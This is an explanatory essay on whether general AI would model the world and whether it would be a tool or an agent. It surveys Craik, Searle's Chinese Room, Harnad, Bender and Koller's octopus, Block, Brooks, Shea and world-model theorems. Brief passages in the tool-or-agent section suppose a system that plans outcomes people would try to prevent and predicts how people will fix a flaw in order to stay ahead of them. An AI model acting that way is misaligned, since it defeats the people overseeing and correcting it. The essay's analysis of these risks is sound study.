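# Whether a general AI can model reality, and whether it would be a tool or an autonomous agent

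## The two questions and the terms they need

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Two questions about AGI keep coming up in writing on AI safety. The first is whether it would have a model of the world, meaning an internal representation of things like streets, objects and people, and how closely that model would resemble a human's. The second is whether it would be a tool that people use or an agent with its own aims. The questions are separate because a machine can model part of the world without having aims of its own, as a route planner does.

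Holden Karnofsky's 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* uses Google Maps as an example. The program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the screen. A self-driving car could use the same map and scoring, but it would take the best-scoring route without a person deciding to follow it. The car would also need to track lanes, cyclists and brake lights from second to second. That extra information isn't what makes it drive, since an engineer could put all of it on a screen and leave the steering to a person.

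### Craik's small-scale model

The idea of an inner model is older than the field of artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought imitates the processes it is about. In his account, a person reasons by first translating an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, then deriving new symbols from those, and finally translating the result back into events, for instance by building a bridge to the finished design. The engineer can learn whether the bridge will bear a train without building a series of bridges and running trains over them. Craik wrote that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, choose the best and react to situations before they arose.

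Craik defined a model as any physical system whose parts are related in the same way as the parts of the process it imitates. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, is an arrangement of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea, but it adds together oscillations of various frequencies, and the sum rises and falls as the water does. So a model in Craik's sense doesn't have to look like what it imitates or exist in a mind. He also expected every such model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. People arguing about AI often forget this and treat a single silly error as proof that a system has no model at all.

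Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes how AI researchers adopted the idea, abandoned it and later returned to it. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU used a hand-built model to answer questions about blocks on a table. Such models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks held that "the world is its own best model". Machine learning, in which a system builds its own internal approximations from data, revived the idea.

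The modern vocabulary comes from a loop that textbooks draw between a system and its surroundings. The *state* is everything about the environment at one moment that matters for what happens next: for the car, the position and speed of everything near it. The car never receives the state whole. It receives *observations*, such as camera images, and picks an action; the action changes the state, and new observations arrive. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes down the two rules that drive this loop. In slightly simplified notation they are:

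- the *transition function*, p(s′ | s, a): the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action a;
- the *policy*, π(a | h, g): the probability that the system takes action a, given the history h of what it has observed and done, and the task g.

An agent's goals shape its policy but not the transition function. A wet road, for example, lengthens the braking distance whether or not the driver is in a hurry. In the stricter uses of the phrase, a world model is a system's own approximation of the transition function. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) points out that keeping this model separate from the policy lets a system reuse it for a new task without relearning how the world works.

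Planning connects the two. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes a procedure in which a system generates candidate sequences of actions, runs each through its world model, and selects the one it predicts will best achieve the goal, much as Craik's engineer does with bridges.

### Four senses of "world model"

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, starts by noting that the field has no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Most uses of the term fall under one of four senses, which run from weak to strong according to how much they require of a system. A robot vacuum cleaner working in a living room where a cat is asleep on the rug can illustrate all four.

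In the weakest sense, a world model is a record of the present state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, where the world is the real room and the model is the robot's place on a simplified floor plan. On the paper's definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function of its internal activity yields that simplified version of the world, even if the network predicts nothing. The vacuum cleaner qualifies if its network's activity encodes where it is and which patch of floor is blocked. The definition still excludes software that predicts every tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table of move sequences, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no use in calling a model of the game.

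The second sense adds prediction of the next state. The vacuum cleaner's software now predicts that the blocked patch will still be there a second from now and, after some weeks of records, that it will clear at about noon. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the "predictor" level. They warn that good one-step predictions may go badly wrong when a system chains many of them, because each small error feeds the next.

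A causal model, the third sense, is used to answer the question "what if I did this?" Suppose that the vacuum cleaner always starts at noon, and that the cat always leaves at noon because the patch of sunlight has moved off the rug. The records would look the same if the machine were driving the cat away, so they cannot show what would happen if the machine started at ten. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the general rule that records alone are not enough to predict the effect of an action. A shop can learn from its sales records that people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. It cannot learn from those records alone what would happen if it doubled the price, because customers would react to the change, and earlier price rises happened under other conditions. More data of the same kind would not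 help, but experiments or sound assumptions about what causes what would.

Pearl's rule does not necessarily exclude systems that learn only by reading, because text, as Zhu notes, is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. A system trained on text may learn from reports of other people's experiments without ever running one. Testing is needed to determine how much it learns this way.

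The fourth sense is the human one, a working theory of objects, forces and minds. A person who looks at the rug sees an animal that hates noise and will probably leap onto the shelf, knock off the vase and upset the vase's owner. A floor plan accurate to the millimetre would be a faultless world model in the first sense, but it would give the machine no information from which to predict any of this. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, stresses that human world models include other agents as well as physical things, along with rough versions of those agents' own models of the world. Minds are also hard to predict because, as Chu and his co-authors put it, beliefs about the state change the state in the social world. For example, if a route planner tells ten thousand drivers that a side street is clear, the street will fill with traffic.

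A reasonable working definition, close to the third sense, is that a world model is information inside a system that suffices to predict how its environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. Usage varies even among companies that build world models. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) lists "planners", which output actions, as one of three kinds of world model. Its term therefore covers both modelling an environment and choosing actions in it, which the examples of the map and the self-driving car distinguish. A useful first question about any claim that a network has a world model is which sense the evidence supports.

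### How networks learn, and how researchers look inside

Most of the systems in dispute are *language models*. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The first stage of its training is *next-token prediction*, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Nobody enters facts about geography, so a network that gives a high probability to "Lisbon" after "the capital of Portugal is" must have stored something from the text, either about Portugal or only about sentences that mention Portugal. Much of the argument over the first question is about which of these it has stored.

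*Reinforcement learning* trains a system with scores instead of examples. The system tries something and receives a number called the reward, and training strengthens behaviour that earned a high reward. Developers of language models usually apply it after next-token prediction and fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. The network itself is then the model's policy, with the text so far as the history and the next token as the action. A language model uses the same numbers to predict and to choose, which makes its knowledge and conduct much harder to study separately than in a route planner, where an engineer can point to the map and to the code that displays the route.

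Those numbers do not come with labels, so researchers need ways to interpret them. One is a *probe*, which is a small classifier. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they already know some fact, such as whether a product review is favourable, record the internal activity, and train the probe to read the fact from that activity. If a simple probe succeeds on new inputs, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a probe finds a correlation and cannot by itself establish a cause. To establish a cause, they use an *intervention*, in which they change the internal activity on purpose and check whether the network's output changes as predicted.

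A case from 2017, which Li and colleagues retell, has both steps. Researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose activity tracked the reviewer's mood. The network produced negative text when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. So the network used the information, although this neuron did not determine every character. An intervention does not show where such information came from, however. Simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough information about geography and social life. If a probe finds the same information inside a network that received such counts as input, it may have come from the data rather than from the network's own processing.

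### Three questions inside "tool or agent"

The terms in the second question are harder to define than those in the first. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of deployed systems, notes that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition and traces the idea of an artificial agent through cybernetics, artificial life, software engineering, reinforcement learning and philosophy. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, considering how loosely people can specify a task, how directly the system's actions affect the world, how much it behaves as if it had an objective, and how far ahead it plans.

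To ask what could go wrong, we can split "tool or agent?" into three questions: who sets the goal, who carries out the action, and whether the system chooses actions for their outcomes. Even in simple cases, one answer can suggest a tool while another suggests an agent.

| System | Who sets the goal | Who carries out the action | Does it select for outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner on a phone | The driver | The driver | Yes, among routes |
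| Self-driving car with a chosen destination | The owner | The car | Yes |
| Lawn sprinkler on a timer | The owner | The sprinkler | No |
| Imagined advice program with an aim nobody gave it | The program | Its users | Yes |

A rough test for the third question is whether a system changes its action when the likely result of that action changes. The sprinkler may run all summer without supervision, but it fails this test because it waters the lawn even in the rain. The planner passes because it offers another route when a road is closed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes agency from autonomy, which is the extent to which a designer means a system to run without its user's involvement. A program that runs calculations in the background all day can have a lot of autonomy and little agency.

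Setting a goal also includes being able to change it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classifies a car that people would call autonomous as only "delegated" as long as its owner picks the destination and can override the trip. It calls a system autonomous once nobody retains authority over it, even if people originally gave it its goal. A system can be said to have goals of its own if it keeps an aim across users and instructions and pursues it unasked, wherever the aim came from.

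Karnofsky's distinction between software that reports the best option and software that executes it depends mostly on who carries out the action, which can change quickly even when the network stays the same. A language model on its own only produces text, but a few pages of ordinary software, called a *scaffold*, can run the model in a loop, carry out its outputs as commands and feed back the results. By contrast, the imagined advice program carries out nothing itself but can still achieve its goal through the people who follow its advice.

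Both questions bear on catastrophic risk, meaning harm to whole societies or to humanity at large. To reach a distant outcome that people would try to prevent, a system has to predict what each step will do and how those people will respond. This takes a causal model that includes a fair amount about human behavior. But a system can predict without planning. Chu and his co-authors mention weather emulators, which can simulate how the weather will unfold with no planner attached. Harm at scale also requires something to act on a plan, which could be the system, a scaffold around it, or people who trust its output too much or want the harm themselves. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), many writers worry about a capable system affecting its surroundings without anyone having instructed it to.

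A program can do damage without much of a model of the world. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, contains almost no information about the people trying to stop it. It spreads until they find and repair the flaw it uses. A program that could predict the repair and act on that prediction would be far harder to stop.

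## Philosophical arguments about whether a symbol-processing system can represent the world

A program that predicts how people will repair a flaw seems to need information about those people. Some philosophers deny that anything inside a program can be *about* people, or anything else, except as interpreted by whoever reads its output. They call aboutness *intentionality*, which has no special connection with intentions. A state *represents* a thing if it is about that thing and can be wrong about it, as a map can be wrong about a town.

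### The Chinese Room

John Searle directed his argument at a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could work that out from a stored script of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story, a view Searle called "strong AI". He did not object to the weaker claim that computers are useful for studying the mind.

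Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, of which he cannot read a word. More batches arrive, with rules in English for matching shapes to shapes and handing certain shapes back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the shapes he hands back answers. With good enough rules, nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. His argument amounts to this:

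1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. Searle, in the room, understands no Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The "systems reply" to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the system would contain nothing that isn't in him. Searle argues that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese, and concludes that the system wouldn't either.

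That last inference is doubtful, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a man's kidney can weigh 150 grams even though the man weighs far more. Searle's better argument is that the only reason anyone has given to believe there is a second, Chinese-speaking mind in his head is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is what's in dispute. He adds that if processing information were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. Defenders of the view that the system understands therefore need some mark of understanding other than the answers.

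The "robot reply", from Yale, proposes connecting the computer to a camera, arms and legs. Searle notes that this concedes that cognition isn't only symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and some of his outputs move the legs, but he doesn't know that, and he still doesn't learn what the symbols mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects the robot reply with causal theories of reference, which hold, roughly, that a word stands for whatever is linked to its use by the right chain of causes. On such a theory, the symbols can refer to things whether or not the man inside knows where they come from, just as signals in the brain can without any single cell knowing their source.

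Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as thinking machines, but he denied that a program could be enough by itself, without the causal powers of a brain or something equivalent. His Chinese room argument also assumes that the room answers questions correctly, so its rulebook must contain whatever is needed to infer, for example, that a customer served a burnt hamburger didn't eat it. Even if Searle is right, then, his argument puts no limit on how well a machine can predict or plan, and a machine that produced battle plans would be dangerous whether or not anything inside it understood them.

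The Chinese room example is persuasive partly because readers imagine what it is like to be in the room, which is a question about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that people who reject Searle's link between consciousness and understanding can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. Representation, at least, seems possible without consciousness. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes someone walking down a busy street whose brain tracks the path and the other pedestrians and adjusts each step without any conscious thought. Learning whether a machine could be conscious would not tell us whether it has a world model.

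### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad derived a narrower problem from Searle's and thought he could see a solution. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could have meaning without a human interpreter, whether or not the machine understood anything.

Harnad thought that nobody could learn Chinese as a *first* language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, because each entry explains one unknown string with other unknown strings. Codebreakers sometimes decipher ancient languages in a similar way, but they already have a first language and a lifetime of experience. He argued that a symbol system handles its tokens purely by shape, that the shapes are arbitrary, and that defining tokens by other tokens only leads to more tokens. He concluded that some tokens must connect to something that isn't a symbol.

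Harnad proposed connecting symbols to the world through the senses. A system would learn from experience to pick out horses and stripes, and would attach a name to each. It could then acquire "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Harnad suggested neural networks for the learning, and he didn't count them as symbol systems, because their internal patterns don't combine according to a formal grammar. This makes it hard to say how his argument applies to language models, which are networks that learn from text. In a footnote he wrote that access to the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still holds that text is as ungrounded as any other symbol.

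The disputed claim is that relations among symbols can never give them meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) rejects it and argues that symbols may well get their meanings from other symbols. Harnad's zebra example lends this some support, since it shows that someone who knows horses and stripes from experience can learn what a zebra is from a description. Harnad would still insist on the direct experience of horses and stripes. He also wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for people trying to model the mind. If an ungrounded system did everything its builders wanted, they would have no reason to demand that its symbols have meaning of their own.

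### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar argument against language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as a relation between forms and something outside language, primarily what speakers use the forms to convey. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding e means recovering i.

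In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable. It is very good at statistics and learns to predict what the second islander will reply to the first. One day it cuts the cable and replies in his place. It handles small talk well. When the first islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", a phrase that followed similar messages in the past. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

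The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning relates linguistic forms to things outside language.
2. Training on text alone supplies only the forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So training on text alone cannot teach meaning, however much text there is.

Critics can accept the definition of meaning and still doubt that text contains only one side of the relation, because what people write depends on the world they live in and carries traces of it. Bender and Koller come close to admitting this in a second example, in which a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run, and then has to execute one. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably get the meaning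 of Java from these tests, provided that its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This is a large concession, because ordinary writing is full of passages that work like unit tests, such as accident reports and letters about what happened when somebody hit a bear with a stick. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network must be specially equipped to learn from them.

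When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models generate usable advice about bears and long working programs. The argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and developers now also train models on images, people's ratings and the results of running code, so this improvement doesn't refute it outright. But it is hard to say what performance would. Bender and Koller allowed that accurate translation, learned from unpaired texts in two languages, would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggested that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This reply preserves their conclusion but makes it predict less about what such systems can do.

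### Block's machine

Ned Block had already argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that performance alone could not decide such questions. Only finitely many typed conversations fit into an hour, so he imagines a huge team writing out every one in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps using the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that opens with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine finds a conversation that opens with all three lines so far, and so on.

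Such a machine could converse for an hour as well as Aunt Bertha could. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. If he is right, being able to converse sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it also matters how a system arrives at its answers.

One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. He roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that a conversation contains a hundred sentences per hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*.

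That is a fair answer to a definition, but the size of the lookup table can still serve as evidence about how an actual machine works. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers can't store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so if it does well on questions nobody has asked before, it must compute its answers in some more compact way. That method may still be shallow. Bender and Koller cite a reasoning test on which BERT, an early language model, did remarkably well. Its score fell to chance after researchers added negated versions of the questions, so that telltale words no longer gave away the answer. Many such shortcuts lie between a lookup table and a world model, and telling which one a system uses can require examining its processing. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, add that mistakes are ambiguous too, because a system can have an ability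 and still fail to show it on a particular test.

### Intelligence without a model

Brooks, the roboticist who called the world its own best model, doubted that intelligence needed inner representations at all. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described a series of mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. They had no central map or planner. Several simple layers of control worked side by side, each linking sensors to motors. One steered the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Brooks reasoned that coping with a real environment doesn't require a stored model, since these robots managed it by sensing and reacting, and that engineers could reach higher intelligence by adding more layers of the same kind.

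The argument is weak where it moves from offices to higher intelligence. A robot can sense a wall before hitting it, but it can't sense that a shop will have closed by the time it gets there. Later theorems make this precise for agents that can reach many different goals. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) accepts that Brooks's robots had no representations, and cites an argument by Taddeo and Floridi that such robots could learn to recognise individual things but not general kinds, so at best they would acquire something like proper names.

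In *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, the computational psychologist Elan Barenholtz extends the challenge to language models and brains. He argues that a language model stores no facts and no model of the world. It produces a word, takes that word back in as input, and produces the next. He thinks brains do much the same with experiences and actions, so that how far away a door looks is a cue for how to move rather than a picture of the door. His main argument is that reconstructing the world would waste effort. Brains exist to produce useful behaviour, and if the signals from the senses contain enough information to reconstruct the world, a brain could use that information to drive behaviour directly.

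One of his own examples shows the problem with the word "directly". Coal in sunshine sends more light to the eye than white paper does in a room, but people still see the coal as black and the paper as white. Someone looking for paper therefore can't go by the amount of light reaching the eye. The brain has to combine that amount with information about the lighting to get a value that stays the same when the lighting changes, and so tracks the paper's surface. A defender of world models would call that value a representation. A cue for movement can also be about the door, because it guides people through doors only if it varies with the door's distance.

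The loop that Barenholtz describes covers what happens in a language model between one word and the next, but not what the network computes to choose each word. He himself mentions that researchers have read the latitudes and longitudes of cities from language models' internal activity. He can still ask whether the models use that information.

### Maps that do some work

Marco Facchin notes that philosophers of cognitive science are increasingly drawn to an account that defines representation partly by use. On this account, a structure inside a system represents the world if the relations among its parts mirror relations in the world, as in Craik's definition of a model, and if the system succeeds by using that match.

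Shea defines the mirroring exactly. Take some inner items v₁, v₂ and so on, with a relation V that holds between some of them, and some outside things with a relation H. The two sides have a *structural correspondence* if a function f assigns an outside thing to each item so that, for every pair of items,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

where the double arrow means "if and only if". On a street map the items are printed dots, and f assigns a building to each dot. If a centimetre of paper stands for 100 metres of ground, V could be "within 5 cm of" and H "within 500 m of". The dots for the station and the museum are 3 cm apart, so V holds between them, and H holds between the buildings, which are 300 m apart. The zoo's dot is 12 cm from the station's, and neither relation holds.

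Correspondence alone is too easy to find to count as representation. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London, already corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India under some mapping, yet the British still went to the trouble of surveying India. He therefore also requires that the system's processing respond to V, that H matter to what the system is doing, and that the match help explain the system's success. The street map and its reader together meet these conditions, because a visitor judges distances on the paper, and distances on the ground decide whether she reaches the museum before it closes. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and one could rank the calls to match how high off the ground each predator lives. But the monkeys respond to each call by itself and never compare them, so the ranking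 fails the first condition and represents nothing.

Searle would object that a street map gets its meaning from the visitor who reads it, but Shea's main example has no reader. A rat's brain contains *place cells*, each active when the rat is in a particular spot. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring spots become linked, so that activity in one sets off activity in the next. The rat uses these links to choose short routes to food, and it reaches the food because the links match the layout of the ground.

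Researchers can test this. Suppose a printer's error moves the zoo's dot next to the station's. A visitor who relies on the map will set out for the zoo on foot, allow too little time, and misjudge the distance from the zoo to everything else. Printing the dot in another colour would cause none of these mistakes. In Block's machine, by contrast, altering one stored conversation changes no other, because the machine doesn't use the relations between entries. Researchers can therefore test whether a network has a map by looking for one with a probe, altering it, and checking whether a whole family of answers shifts to match the altered map.

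Millière and Buckner compare relying on the probe alone to reading a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might recover the word, but the pond doesn't represent it. Researchers have intervened on small networks trained on moves in the board game Othello, and others have tested whether networks trained on taxi routes contain a coherent street map.

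Such experiments can't satisfy Searle, who would see only more elaborate symbol manipulation. They do help with an objection from the neuroscientist John Krakauer, which Shea (2022) answers in his replies to critics. Krakauer opposes positing representations when they seem unnecessary for explaining behaviour. If altering a supposed map changes many answers in just the way the map predicts, those changes are hard to explain without the map.

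A harder problem is what the map represents. Shea ties representation to the outcomes that evolution or learning has reinforced, and in a network trained only on text, that outcome is correct prediction of text. A sceptic can therefore say that an internal layout of London's streets represents the way people write about London. It is hard to tell whether the layout represents the city or the writing unless the two differ. For example, a network that had learned about London only from novels might find its way around the city quite well, but it would also treat Sherlock Holmes as a real resident of 221B Baker Street.

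## Theorems on when competence requires a world model

Brooks's robots got around an office without a map, but their tasks were simple. Someone who can reach any address in London on request, by a good route and with errands on the way, must have information about the streets. Researchers have tried to turn this intuition into theorems about what information a system must contain, given what it can do. Such a theorem would apply to any sufficiently competent system, including a neural network that nobody can interpret.

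### The good regulator theorem

The most famous attempt comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning the two share a structure. They added that a living brain, so far as it succeeds as a regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations of the paper but notes that people still dispute whether it proves its title's claim.

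Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem shows only that the best and simplest regulator of a system has one fixed response to each state. That is all their "model" amounts to, and it isn't a model in any ordinary sense. John Wentworth goes through the proof in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. A regulator sees the system's state and responds, and the state and response together determine the outcome. The best regulator is the one with the most predictable outcomes. If a regulator sometimes brings about outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state, it could make its outcomes more predictable by always choosing whichever is more common overall, so it isn't the best. If two responses lead to the same outcome, switching between them adds needless complexity, so the simplest regulator uses only one.

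Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the regulator's fixed response to each state could be the same for every state. A bricked-up doorway, for example, reliably controls who enters a house. It blocks every burglar in the same way, so its response to each is fixed, and by this definition it is a model of burglars. Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so a device that only copied its input could also count as a model.

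A recent version uses a better notion of "model" but still doesn't show that a regulator must have one. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer doesn't have to interpret it that way, and the environment those beliefs describe may not be the real one.

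Wentworth's own repair requires the regulator to store as little information as possible. The regulator is like a doctor who examines a patient in the evening and leaves a note for a colleague, who will have to make a decision overnight that neither can foresee. The note must be as short as possible while still allowing the best decision, whatever comes up. Wentworth proves that it must contain exactly the probabilities of the patient's possible conditions, given the examination. Leaving out any of this would make some decision worse, and adding more would lengthen the note without improving any decision. The proof assumes that the possible decisions are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different choices on at least one of them.

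The internal model principle of Francis and Wonham (1976) is a related result from engineering. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes it as a formal version, for linear control, of Conant and Ashby's requirement. Roughly, a controller can completely cancel a regular disturbance, such as a steady swell rocking a ship, only if it contains something that generates the same rhythm. That is a real model, but only of the swell. A system needs a broader model when it has to be ready for many different tasks.

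### Depth, failure rate and the bound

Richens and his co-authors at Google DeepMind based their theorem on this variety of tasks. They use "world model" to mean an approximation of the transition function.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. One example is a delivery robot in an office building. One door is stiff and swings shut by itself, and it opens seven out of ten times when the robot pushes it.

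A simple goal is to reach one of a set of acceptable states, or take one of a set of acceptable actions, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be chained, as in "get to the kitchen, then start the dishwasher", and the number of subgoals in the chain is its *depth*, n. A goal can also consist of alternatives, in which case its depth is that of the longest alternative. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to compare its chances of repairing the machine with its chances of finding the engineer.

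The *failure rate*, δ, is a form of *regret* that measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, an agent with failure rate δ succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could reach. Failing at a goal that no policy could achieve therefore does not count against the agent. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must succeed at least 30% of the time.

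The theorem concerns any agent that meets this standard for some n greater than 1. For each transition, with true probability P, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An outsider could compute P̂ just by giving the agent goals and noting which action it picks, without opening it up or knowing how anyone trained it. Here is the bound for a few cases:

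| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

Halving an agent's success rate loosens the bound surprisingly little. Even an agent with only a hundredth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it maintains that rate over ten thousand subgoals. But in the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could be flawless at goals of depth 101 and still treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with finite horizons need not learn about rare transitions, and rare events are often the ones people worry about most.

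Planning works out a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and his co-authors add the remaining case, working out a model from a policy and a goal.

### Reading a probability off a bet

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model that is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose we want to know what the delivery robot's policy implies about the stiff door. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: it turns left first and the door then opens *at most* k times in ten pushes, or it turns right first and the door then opens *more than* k times. The first move commits the robot to one of these alternatives. We query the policy only for that move, then repeat with a different k.

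With a true probability of 0.7, the chances are as follows:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives 0.7, the probability we wanted. The published algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k before dividing, which gives 0.65 here, but the difference shrinks as the number of pushes grows. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push takes two subgoals, one for getting to the door and pushing and one for the result, and the opening move adds one more.

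The switching point doesn't determine the probability exactly. A perfect agent would also switch at 7 if the door opened 66% or 73% of the time. With a hundred pushes, the range of probabilities that fits a single switching point narrows to about one percentage point. The estimate is less precise if the agent is imperfect. At δ = 0.5, the robot may take the worse side of a bet as long as that side has at least half the better side's chance of winning. At k = 6 it may already turn left, since 0.35 is more than half of 0.65, and at k = 7 it may still turn right. By k = 8 it has to turn left. So we might estimate the probability as 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

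Bets about a door are ordinary members of a large class of goals, those that involve several steps and a choice between alternatives. An agent can't be good at the whole class without being good at these bets, and it may seem obvious that an agent that wins them has information about the door. The proof uses only about n goals for each transition.

The goals can also be simpler. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) recovers the probabilities by having the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. For our door, three openings in a row (a chance of 0.34) are more likely than one failure (0.30), but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. A perfect agent's two choices therefore show that the probability of the door opening is between 0.68 and 0.72. For deterministic agents, the error of this method shrinks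 in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, compared with 1/√n for the bound above.

### When no model is needed

Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent whose goals all concern the very next step doesn't need a model in this sense. To maximise the chance of reaching some set of states at the next step, an agent only has to know which action is best, not whether that action works nine times in ten or once in a thousand. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. So no one could use such an agent's choices to put any limits on a transition probability.

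This explains why the bricked-up doorway was an effective objection to Conant and Ashby. Keeping burglars out is one task with one best response. Brooks's robots don't contradict the theorem either, because they mostly reacted to what was in front of them.

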